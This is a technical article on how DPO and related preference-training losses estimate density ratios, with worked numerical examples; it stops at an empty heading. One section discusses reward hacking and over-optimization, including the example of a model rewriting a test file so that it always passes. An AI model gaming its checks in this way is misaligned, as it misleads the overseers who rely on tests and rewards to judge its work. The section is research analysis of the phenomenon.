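# Implicit rewards as density ratios, and what that predicts about reward hacking

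## Preference training, implicit rewards and density ratios

Preference training is a stage, usually late in a language model's development, in which developers adjust the model toward answers that people prefer. They use comparisons in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses these comparisons to train a separate network that scores answers, then trains the language model to earn high scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a scoring network.

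"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" shows that a model trained with DPO implicitly assigns a reward to any answer. Up to a scale factor, this reward is the logarithm of a density ratio, which is the answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the model before DPO. Statisticians have estimated density ratios from samples for decades, mostly for purposes unrelated to chatbots, and they know fairly well when the estimates go wrong.

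### The probability of an answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, conditional on the prompt $x$ and on the tokens already written. The probability of a whole answer $y$ with $L$ tokens is the product of these:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{L} \pi(y^k \mid x, y^{<k})$$

A three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. Answers of several hundred tokens have tiny probabilities, so in practice people use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The symbol $\pi$ stands for "policy", a reinforcement learning term that here means only a distribution over answers for each prompt.

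The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the frozen model from which training started. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, and training has changed the model's probabilities for them as follows.

| Answer | Reference policy | Trained policy | Density ratio | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2 | +0.69 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |

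The density ratio of an answer is its probability in the third column divided by its probability in the second. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence of the trained policy from the reference is the average log ratio over answers that the trained policy produces, which here is 0.25 × (−0.69) + 0.50 × 0.69 + 0.25 × 0, or about 0.17 nats. The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural, and a log ratio of one nat means a factor of $e$, about 2.7. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

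Suppose a fourth answer, D, has probability zero under the reference policy. D is then outside the policy's support, the set of outcomes with non-zero probability, and its density ratio has a zero in the denominator. Language models almost never give an answer a probability of exactly zero, so the problem is usually milder. The answer is possible, but the data contain nothing like it, which statisticians call poor coverage.

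### What the comparisons contain

Each entry in a preference dataset holds a prompt, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives an example from PRISM, a dataset that covers 1,500 people in 75 countries and 21 language models. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that the user should check recent sources. The person preferred the second answer, which is more up to date, more cautious and more than fifteen times as long. The label doesn't record which of these qualities led to the choice.

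To get from labels to scores one needs a model of how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every answer a reward $r(x,y)$ and assumes that the log-odds of preferring one answer to another equal the difference of their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two answers have equal rewards, the model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Adding ten to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes none of the predicted choices, so, as Liu and colleagues note, comparisons can identify only differences in reward. The model also assumes that all of an answer's merits can be placed on one scale and, in its plain form, that all annotators share that scale.

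In RLHF, developers fit an explicit reward model to the labels. They take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train the network to maximize the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula assigns to the observed choices.

### The objective and its optimum

With a reward in hand, the obvious next step is to look for the policy with the highest average reward. Developers rarely do this without a brake, since a policy that drifts far from its starting point can exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving. The standard objective therefore charges for distance from the reference policy:

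$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The coefficient $\beta$ is the penalty, in units of reward, for each nat of KL divergence from the reference policy. At $\beta = 0.1$, a divergence of one nat carries a penalty of 0.1. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the policy move far from the reference.

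This problem has an exact solution. In principle the policy can choose its distribution separately for each prompt, so it is enough to solve it for one. Write both terms as a single sum over answers, take $-\beta$ outside, and move the reward inside the logarithm:

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\Big[r(x,y) - \beta \log \tfrac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big] = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y\mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}$$

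The right-hand side looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms in its denominator do not add up to one. Call their sum $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and divide by it. The result is a proper distribution,

$$\pi^{\ast}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

and the objective becomes $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{\ast}) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The policy has no influence on the last term. The KL term is at its best when it is zero, which happens only at $\pi = \pi^{\ast}$.

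The best policy is therefore the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled. An answer with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability, however high its reward. The formula is of little direct use because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and answers of 100 tokens, the sum has about $10^{470}$ terms.

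### From the optimum to the DPO loss

DPO gets round this by reading the formula backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\ast}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt but not the answer, so it appears in both rewards and cancels. If the data gave an absolute score for each answer instead of comparisons, $Z(x)$ would remain in the equation.

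What remains is to put a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^{\ast}$, and to minimize the negative log-likelihood of the labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\hat r(y)$ is the implicit reward, $\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. If the fit is perfect, it equals the true reward up to a constant for each prompt. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) use the name "direct alignment algorithms" for DPO and relatives such as IPO and SLiC, which apply a different loss to the same difference of log ratios.

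The table of three answers shows how strongly the relationship between preference rates and the policy's probabilities depends on $\beta$. At $\beta = 1$, the implicit rewards equal the log ratios, B leads A by 1.39, and the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people prefer B to A 80% of the time. If 80% is instead the observed rate, an exact fit requires a gap in log ratios of $\ln 4 / \beta$. At $\beta = 1$, the trained policy then makes B twice as probable as A. At $\beta = 0.1$, the gap is 13.9 nats, and the policy makes B about 524,000 times as probable as A.

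### Why a classifier learns a density ratio

Statisticians usually have samples from two distributions $p$ and $q$, no formula for either, and a wish to know $p(x)/q(x)$. (In this setting $x$ is any outcome, not a prompt.) A common method is to train a classifier. Pool equal numbers of samples from each, label those from $p$ with 1 and those from $q$ with 0, and apply Bayes' rule:

$$P(1\mid x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

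$$\frac{P(1\mid x)}{P(0\mid x)} = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

$$\log\frac{P(1\mid x)}{P(0\mid x)} = \log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

A classifier trained with a logistic loss outputs an estimate of the log-odds on the left of the last line. When the two classes have equal prior probability, a perfect classifier therefore outputs the log density ratio, as *Your copula is a classifier in disguise* (2024) states. If the classes differ in size, the output shifts by a constant, the log of the prior odds, as the derivation in *NAS-X* (2023) shows.

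Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012), in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*, used the identity to learn a distribution. Their method trains a classifier to tell the data from artificial noise drawn from a known density, then recovers the data's density from the ratio. They proved that with unlimited data and an unrestricted classifier, the method has a single optimum, at the true density, provided that the noise has non-zero density wherever the data do. If all the data are positive numbers and all the noise is negative, this condition fails, and the method can't recover the data's density however many samples of each it has.

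Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, require the same condition on support. They also require the model to be correctly specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters equals the true ratio. As an example of a misspecified model, suppose that answers A, B and C are 10, 20 and 30 words long, and that the model can only fit a straight line from length to log ratio. The true log ratios are −0.69, 0.69 and 0, which no line passes through. The least-squares line gives −0.35, 0 and 0.35, so it ranks C, the longest answer, highest, although B has the highest true ratio. More samples of the same three answers would not correct the ranking.

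DPO's loss has the form of a classifier's logistic loss, with a difference of log density ratios as the log-odds. The match is imperfect because DPO trains on pairs with a labelled order, not on samples of $\pi^{\ast}$ and samples of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) therefore recasts DPO as estimating the ratio between the probabilities of the two possible orders.

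### Reward hacking when there is no reward model

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimizing an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if either it or the true reward is constant, so practically every useful proxy is hackable in principle.

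*Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed in which models solve arithmetic puzzles by writing code, has about the simplest concrete case of reward hacking. The proxy reward is 1 when the test file reports success, and a model hacks it when the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0, for example by rewriting the test so that it always passes. Few tasks have such a clearly defined true reward. For the others, *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking relative to a base policy. If the base policy is ordinary human driving, speed is a reasonable proxy for what commuters want, because higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. A policy that maximizes speed is hacking if it leaves commuters worse off than ordinary driving does. In preference training, the natural candidate for the base policy is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

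In reward over-optimization, true quality rises and then falls as optimization continues, while the learned reward keeps rising. Rafailov and colleagues trace the term to work by Gao and colleagues on RLHF, and they found a similar rise and fall in quality with DPO, IPO and SLiC.

These definitions need two rewards, a proxy and a true one. In RLHF, the proxy is a separate, fixed reward model, so one can score any answer with it and observe its scores rising while human judges become less satisfied. DPO has no separate reward model. Substituting the implicit reward of $\pi_\theta$ into the formula for the optimal policy gives $\pi_\theta$ itself, with $Z(x) = 1$, so at every step of training the policy is already the exact optimum of its own implicit reward. Training cannot optimize the policy against a fixed proxy, because the implicit reward changes with the policy. This is why Rafailov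 and colleagues call reward hacking "not well-defined" for these algorithms, even though the models deteriorate in much the same way as under RLHF.

Two meanings of reward hacking are still usable without an explicit reward model. The first is overoptimization, which researchers can look for using only an outside judge of quality and a measure of how far the policy has moved, such as KL divergence. The second treats the implicit reward as an estimate of the true reward and asks which answers it overrates. In RLHF, an overrated answer does harm only once the policy learns to produce it. Under DPO, the implicit reward comes from the policy's own density ratio, so the model already gives an overrated answer too much probability.

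Density-ratio estimators are known to fail when samples are few, when the samples omit possible outcomes, when the two distributions are far apart, and when the model cannot express the true ratio. These failures might predict the ones that appear in preference-trained models, above all long answers and quality that rises and then falls. To test this, we would need to derive from the theory which answers become overrated and how this changes with $\beta$, the amount of data and the size of the model. Predicting only that estimates will contain errors would be compatible with any result. The failures may also have causes unrelated to density ratios. Rafailov and colleagues give two prevailing explanations of overoptimization in ordinary RLHF, unfamiliar answers and misspecified rewards, and both apply to explicit reward models, which don't write the reward as a density ratio.

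## Which density ratio a preference loss estimates

Papers that treat preference training as density-ratio estimation use different ratios. Some use the ratio in the implicit reward, which is the trained policy's probability of an answer divided by the reference policy's. Others use an answer's frequency among the chosen answers divided by its frequency among the rejected ones. A third ratio, defined for a pair of answers, is the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ divided by the probability that they prefer $y_2$ to $y_1$. DPO's loss estimates this third ratio, and the policy's ratio to the reference follows from it through $\beta$. Several other methods instead estimate the chosen-to-rejected ratio or a close variant.

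### One dataset, three ratios

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 1/2. A's reward exceeds B's by ln 3, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people choose A over B 75% of the time. To build a dataset, a developer repeatedly samples two answers independently from the reference policy and asks an annotator to choose. A quarter of the pairs contain A twice, a quarter contain B twice, and half contain one of each.

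In the mixed pairs, A is chosen three times as often as B, so the odds between the two orders are 3 to 1. Counting answers instead of pairs gives a different ratio. A is the chosen answer in every A–A pair (1/4 of the data) and in three quarters of the mixed pairs (3/8 of the data), so it makes up 5/8 of the chosen answers. It makes up 3/8 of the rejected ones, so its ratio of chosen to rejected is 5/3. The optimal policy gives a third ratio, $3^{1/\beta}$ to 1 in favour of A, because it multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$.

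| Ratio | Value for A | Value for B | A's value divided by B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen to rejected | 5/3 | 3/5 | 25/9, about 2.78 |
| Optimal policy to reference, β = 1 | 3/2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Optimal policy to reference, β = 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.000034 | 3¹⁰ = 59,049 |

Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2025), in *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, use the general formula for the chosen answers. If $\lambda$ is the distribution that both candidates come from, then under Bradley–Terry

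$$p_{\text{chosen}}(y) = 2\,\lambda(y)\,w(y), \qquad w(y) = \sum_{y'} \lambda(y')\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)$$

Here $w(y)$ is the answer's win rate against a random opponent, which is 5/8 for A. The chosen-to-rejected ratio is $w/(1-w)$, the odds of beating a random opponent, whereas the order ratio gives the odds of beating a particular opponent. The chosen-to-rejected ratio therefore depends on the pool of opponents. If the developer removes the A–A and B–B pairs, the ratio becomes 3 for A and 1/3 for B, and their quotient rises from 25/9 to 9, while the order odds remain 3.

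The chosen-to-rejected ratio ranks answers correctly, since a higher reward means a higher win rate, but it distorts the differences between their rewards. Take three equally likely answers with rewards 0, ln 3 and ln 9. Each step up in reward triples the odds of winning a direct comparison. The win rates are 17/60, 30/60 and 43/60, so the first step multiplies an answer's share of the chosen answers by 1.76 and the second by only 1.43. No single exponent turns both factors into 3. Mikkola and colleagues prove the continuous version of this for recovering an expert's beliefs from comparisons. The correction that turns the density of chosen points into the target density varies from point to point, and their method has to estimate it separately.

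### DPO as a classifier of ordered pairs

Gutmann, Kleinegesse and Rhodes (2022), in *Statistical applications of contrastive learning*, write the logistic loss for telling samples $u_i$ of a distribution $p$ from equally many samples $v_i$ of a distribution $q$ as

$$J(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\log\big(1+e^{-h(u_i)}\big) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\log\big(1+e^{h(v_i)}\big)$$

With enough data, the minimum of $J$ is at $h = \log p - \log q$. To get DPO, let each sample be an ordered pair of answers. The samples from $p$ are the dataset's pairs with the chosen answer first, and the samples from $q$ are the same pairs with the rejected answer first. Let $h(y_1,y_2)$ be the implicit reward of the first answer minus that of the second. Swapping the answers flips the sign of $h$, so the two sums in $J$ are equal, and $J$ is twice the DPO loss.

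This classifier learns the ratio of the density of chosen-first pairs to the density of swapped pairs. If the candidates come independently from $\lambda$, the chosen-first pairs have density $2\lambda(y_1)\lambda(y_2)\,\sigma(r(y_1)-r(y_2))$, and the swapped pairs have the same density with the two rewards exchanged. The $\lambda$ terms cancel, so the ratio is $\exp(r(y_1)-r(y_2))$. The ratio is the same if developers select the pairs in some other way, provided that the labels within each pair still follow Bradley–Terry.

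Kim and colleagues express the same thing with two ratios, both with the rejected answer's side on top:

$$R_{\text{data}} = \frac{p(y_l \succ y_w \mid x)}{p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)}, \qquad R_\theta = \frac{\exp \hat r(y_l)}{\exp \hat r(y_w)}$$

Here $\hat r$ is again the implicit reward. DPO's loss is the average of $\log(1+R_\theta)$, and at its minimum, given enough model capacity, $R_\theta = R_{\text{data}}$. (The logistic loss is one of a family of Bregman divergences that share this minimum.) Solving for the policy gives their Proposition 1. Write $O_\pi$ for the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one under a policy $\pi$, meaning the first answer's probability divided by the second's. At the minimum,

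$$O_{\pi_\theta} = O_{\pi_{\text{ref}}} \left(\frac{1}{R_{\text{data}}}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In the example, the first factor on the right is 1 and the second is $3^{1/\beta}$. If B had instead been 10 times as likely as A under the reference policy, B would still be more likely under the optimal policy at $\beta = 1$, with odds of 0.3 to 1 for A. At $\beta = 0.1$, A would be more likely, with odds of about 5,900 to 1.

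Kim and colleagues point out that such quotients identify the whole policy. If A is three times as probable as B and B twice as probable as C, the probabilities must be 6/9, 2/9 and 1/9, because they sum to one. This requires no normalizing constant, but a chain of comparisons has to connect all the answers.

The exponent $1/\beta$ also magnifies errors. Suppose the annotators in one sample choose A 80% of the time instead of 75%. The estimated order odds rise from 3 to 4, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the policy odds rise from 59,049 to 4¹⁰, about 1.05 million. A fairly accurate estimate of the order ratio can therefore produce a very inaccurate ratio of policy to reference. This error looks small in the implicit reward because the log of the ratio is multiplied by $\beta$.

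Every step so far is an identity except the Bradley–Terry model. A policy can match the order odds of every pair only if the odds are consistent, meaning that the odds of A over B times those of B over C equal those of A over C. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) states more generally that the optimum of the training problem is the annotator's implicit preference distribution if the annotator and the model generate preferences by the same process. Its counterexample is a language model that learns from two annotators with conflicting preferences, with a loss that assumes only one.

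*TokenRatio* (2026) matches ratios at each token rather than over whole answers. It defines a data ratio and a model ratio at each position, given the preceding tokens, and stops at the end of the shorter answer. With enough model capacity, this again recovers the optimal policy. It also assumes that Bradley–Terry describes preferences between unfinished answers, although ordinary datasets label only finished ones.

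### The same loss with independently sampled answers

Other derivations of DPO make different assumptions about where the answers come from. In *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) assume that the chosen answer is a sample from the optimal policy $\pi^*$ and the rejected one is an independent sample from some proposal distribution $\mu$. Training the model to identify which is which is a form of noise-contrastive estimation with a single noise sample, and its loss is the same as DPO's. The loss uses the rejected answer to estimate the normalizing constant.

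Under that assumption, the odds between the two orders are

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)\,\mu(y_2)}{\pi^*(y_2)\,\mu(y_1)} = \frac{\pi^*(y_1)/\mu(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)/\mu(y_2)}$$

so the order ratio really is a quotient of two density ratios of single answers. In a preference dataset, though, an annotator picks the winner out of two candidates. The chosen answer is not a sample from $\pi^*$, and the rejected answer depends on what it lost to.

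In the example, DPO's loss on the original pairs has its minimum at order odds of 3. If the developer shuffles the rejected answers so that each chosen answer gets a random partner, the chosen and rejected answers become independent, and the order odds are (5/8 × 5/8)/(3/8 × 3/8), or 25/9. If the developer replaces the rejected answers with fresh samples from the reference policy, the odds are (5/8 × 1/2)/(3/8 × 1/2), or 5/3. The loss function and the chosen answers are the same in all three cases, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the resulting policies favour A by about 59,000, 27,000 and 165 to 1, respectively.

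Even if the chosen answers come from $\pi^*$ and the rejected ones from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the loss is minimized at $\pi_\theta \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})^{1/\beta}$, which equals $\pi^*$ only when $\beta = 1$. A smaller $\beta$ sharpens the distribution twice, once in the definition of $\pi^*$ and once in the loss.

### Losses that score one answer at a time

Noise Contrastive Alignment (NCA), Direct Density Ratio Optimization (DDRO) and direct imitation learning (DIL) classify or score single answers instead of comparing pairs. In DPO, a constant added to both implicit rewards in a pair cancels. This doesn't happen in a loss on single answers, so each of these methods needs an assumption that fixes the constant. The last column below gives the odds of A over B in the policy that minimizes each loss on the example data, at $\beta = 1$ where the method has a $\beta$.

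| Method | Ratio it is meant to fit | Assumption that turns the ratio into a policy | Odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | One order of a pair to the other | Bradley–Terry labels | 3 |
| NCA, on pairs | Target policy to reference | exp(implicit reward) averages to 1 over the reference | 5/3 |
| DDRO, no KL penalty | Rejected to chosen | The reference is a fixed mixture of chosen and rejected | 5/3 |
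| DIL | Chosen to reference | Rejected answers can stand in for reference samples | 3 |

**NCA.** Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, imagine an answer that comes with equal chance from the target policy or from the reference policy, and train a classifier to guess which. The target is $\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\alpha)$, with a temperature $\alpha$. Their dataset has $K$ answers per prompt with numerical rewards $r_i$, and writing $s_\theta$ for the implicit reward, the loss is

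$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[\,\omega_i \log\sigma\big(s_\theta(y_i)\big) + \tfrac{1}{K}\log\sigma\big(-s_\theta(y_i)\big)\Big], \qquad \omega_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}}$$

All $K$ answers come from the reference policy. The weights $\omega_i$ let them double as samples of the target, because an answer with a high reward counts for more. For preference pairs, which have no numerical rewards, the method lets $\alpha$ go to zero. All the weight then goes to the chosen answer:

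$$-\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w)\big) - \tfrac12\log\sigma\big(-s_\theta(y_w)\big) - \tfrac12\log\sigma\big(-s_\theta(y_l)\big)$$

This is a logistic classifier that separates chosen answers from an equal mixture of chosen and rejected ones. When both candidates come from the reference policy, that mixture is the reference policy's distribution, so at $\beta = 1$ the loss trains the policy to reproduce the distribution of chosen answers, with probabilities 5/8 and 3/8.

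The required assumption is that $\exp(s_\theta)$ averages to one over the reference policy. At $\beta = 1$ this holds automatically, because $\exp(s_\theta)$ is then $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the policy's probabilities sum to one. At a smaller $\beta$ the average is below one unless the policy equals the reference, so the classifier can only approximate its ideal values. For the example at $\beta = 0.1$, solving numerically gives odds of about 37, compared with 59,049 for DPO.

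Fixing the constant has a practical benefit. Under DPO, the probability of the chosen answer can fall during training, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster. In experiments with Mistral models, Chen, He and colleagues found that NCA prevented this fall. They also give a many-answer version of DPO, InfoNCA, whose loss becomes exactly DPO's when $K = 2$ and $\alpha \to 0$. In that limit, however, the answer with the higher reward always wins, whereas under Bradley–Terry it sometimes loses.

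**DDRO.** Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, start from answers that people have labelled good or bad, with no pairing. Write $p^+$ and $p^-$ for the two distributions. The method estimates $g = p^-/p^+$, and it relies on the assumption that

$$\pi_{\text{ref}} = t\,p^+ + (1-t)\,p^-$$

with the same $t$ for every prompt. Dividing by $p^+$ gives $\pi_{\text{ref}}/p^+ = t + (1-t)\,g$. Putting the trained policy in place of $p^+$ and solving for $g$ gives the model's version of the ratio, which goes into a logistic loss:

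$$g_\theta = \frac{1}{1-t}\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \frac{t}{1-t}, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{p^+}\big[\log(1+g_\theta)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{p^-}\big[\log(1+g_\theta^{-1})\big]$$

In the example, $t$ is 1/2 and $g$ is 3/5 for A, so $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ is 0.8 and the policy gives A a probability of 5/8.

The mixture assumption is true by construction if the reference policy wrote all the answers and the share of good labels is the same for every prompt. Neither condition reliably holds in practice. In UltraFeedback, a dataset that many of these papers use, the answers come from a range of other models. People will also approve of fewer answers to a hard prompt than to an easy one, so $t$ changes with the prompt.

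Higuchi and Suzuki prove that the DDRO estimator converges to $p^+$ as data increase, whatever the structure of people's preferences. DPO has no such guarantee. But $p^+$, the distribution of approved answers, differs from the reward-maximizing policy, and no amount of data makes DDRO favour A as strongly as that policy does. In practice the method also adds a KL penalty, which pulls the policy away from $p^+$ and back toward the reference.

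**Direct imitation learning.** Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, aim directly at the distribution of chosen answers, by minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{chosen}})$. This is the same as the RLHF objective with $\beta = 1$ and with $\log(\pi_{\text{chosen}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward. The optimum is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ times the chosen-to-reference ratio, or simply $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$, and so $Z(x) = 1$ without further assumptions. Their default loss fits the ratio by least squares. If $\rho_\theta(y)$ is the density ratio of the trained policy to the reference, the loss is

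$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac12\,\rho_\theta(y_l)^2 - \rho_\theta(y_w)\big]$$

In the theory, the squared term uses samples from the reference policy, but the loss uses rejected answers instead. Xiao and colleagues justify this by saying that they want to lower the probability of rejected answers and that it works well empirically. The substitution changes the target. Without the constraint that probabilities sum to one, the minimum is at the chosen-to-rejected ratio, which in the example would require probabilities of 5/6 for A and 3/10 for B, a total of 17/15. The best proper distribution gives A 3/4, whereas imitating the chosen answers would give it 5/8. This result agrees with DPO at $\beta = 1$ only because there are two answers; with three answers whose rewards are 0, ln 3 and ln 9, the two methods differ. Using both answers of each pair in the squared term, which Xiao and colleagues mention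 as an option, would restore the intended target in the example.

Xiao and colleagues also argue that RLHF itself is a form of imitation learning. They fit $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r)/Z$ to the chosen answers by maximum likelihood, then replace the reference policy inside $Z$ with a distribution that puts half its weight on each answer of the pair. The result is the Bradley–Terry loss. In the example, this replacement changes the odds at the optimum from 5/3 to 3. RLHF therefore imitates the chosen answers only to the extent that the two answers in a pair can represent everything the reference policy might have written.

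The normalization problem recurs in a larger family of methods. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) describes KTO, BCO and KLDO, three more direct alignment algorithms, as estimators of the divergence between chosen and rejected answers. Its Theorem 1 gives the optimal policy as the reference policy reweighted by an increasing function of the chosen-to-rejected ratio. For the version based on reverse KL divergence, the implicit reward at the optimum is the log of that ratio. The theorem assumes that the policy can attain this reward for every answer at once. No policy can do so in the example at $\beta = 1$, because the probabilities would again have to sum to 17/15.

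### The mutual-information reading

Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, interpret DPO through mutual information, which measures how much one random variable reveals about another. It is the KL divergence of their joint distribution from the product of their separate distributions, and it is zero when they are independent. The Donsker–Varadhan formula writes it as a maximum over functions $T$, known as critics:

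$$I = \max_T\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\text{joint}}[T] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{product}}\big[e^{T}\big]\Big\}$$

The best critic is the log of the ratio between the joint density and the product of the marginal densities. Any other critic gives a lower value, so training a critic yields a lower bound on the mutual information.

1. Assume that chosen answers come from a policy $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$ and rejected answers from a policy $\pi_{\text{rejected}}$. The aim is to raise the trained policy's mutual information with $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$ and lower it with $\pi_{\text{rejected}}$.
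2. In the second term of the formula, average over both chosen and rejected answers. This loosens the bound but keeps it valid.
3. Estimate the expression from one chosen and one rejected answer. It becomes $\log\sigma(T(y_w) - T(y_l))$, apart from a constant.
4. Use the implicit reward as the critic. The result is the DPO objective.

The algebra in the last two steps holds for any critic, but the result may not measure mutual information between the trained policy and anything else. Two policies have no joint distribution until someone specifies how to sample them together. The paper's appendix uses the joint distribution of prompts and chosen answers, which does not involve the trained policy. The best critic is therefore $\log(\pi_{\text{chosen}}/\bar\pi)$, where $\bar\pi$ is the equal mixture of chosen and rejected answers. In the example, its values are log 5/4 for A and log 3/4 for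 B. Lv and colleagues reject this critic as computationally demanding and numerically unstable, and use only critics of the form $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{chosen}})$ plus a constant.

To get from there to DPO, they have to replace $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$ by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They assume that $\pi_{\text{chosen}} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(\alpha r)$ and substitute the implicit reward for $r$, which gives

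$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{chosen}}} = (1-\alpha\beta)\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \log Z\right]$$

The critic is then proportional to the implicit reward, but the constant of proportionality is zero when $\alpha = 1/\beta$. In that case $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$ is the optimal policy of the RLHF objective, so the trained policy equals $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$ and the critic is zero for every answer. For a larger $\alpha$ the constant is negative, and the critic ranks answers in the wrong order. The exponential form is also an assumption, and it conflicts with Bradley–Terry labels on independent samples. With rewards of 0, ln 3 and ln 9, for example, a single $\alpha$ would have to produce a factor of 1.76 for the first step and 1.43 for the second, although both steps are ln 3.

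Lv and colleagues extend this interpretation to the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF by swapping the order of a logarithm and an average. They show that the swap introduces only a small error when the policy stays close to the reference. But the swap can only raise the value of the expression, so the result is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

The paper's own method, Mutual Information Optimisation (MIO), replaces the Donsker–Varadhan bound with one based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, whose gradients vary less when there are few rejected answers. Written in terms of the implicit reward, its loss is the same, term for term, as the pairwise NCA loss. Yet the paper tests MIO and NCA as separate methods on Mistral-7B. MIO scores 40.2% and NCA 37.7% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and they score 24.8% and 18.5% on the algebra problems of AQuA-RAT. Since the losses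 are identical, the gaps must come from $\beta$, other training settings or chance.

It is hard to tell from benchmarks which density ratio is best to fit. Xiao et al. and Lv et al. each trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with DPO and, separately, with direct imitation learning, and got opposite rankings on GSM8K. Xiao et al. measured 32.2% for imitation learning and 21.8% for DPO, which scored below the starting model. Lv et al. measured 36.5% for DPO and 28.4% for imitation learning, which scored below the starting model.

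## The family of losses that fit the same ratio

DPO's logistic loss is one way to fit the order ratio of a pair. Density-ratio estimators measure the error of an estimated ratio in different ways, and the standard measures are all Bregman divergences. Kim and colleagues used these divergences to build a family of preference losses called Bregman preference optimization (BPO), which includes DPO as a special case. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, every loss in the family produces the same policy as DPO. Otherwise the results can differ, because each loss weights the pairs differently.

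### One convex function, one loss

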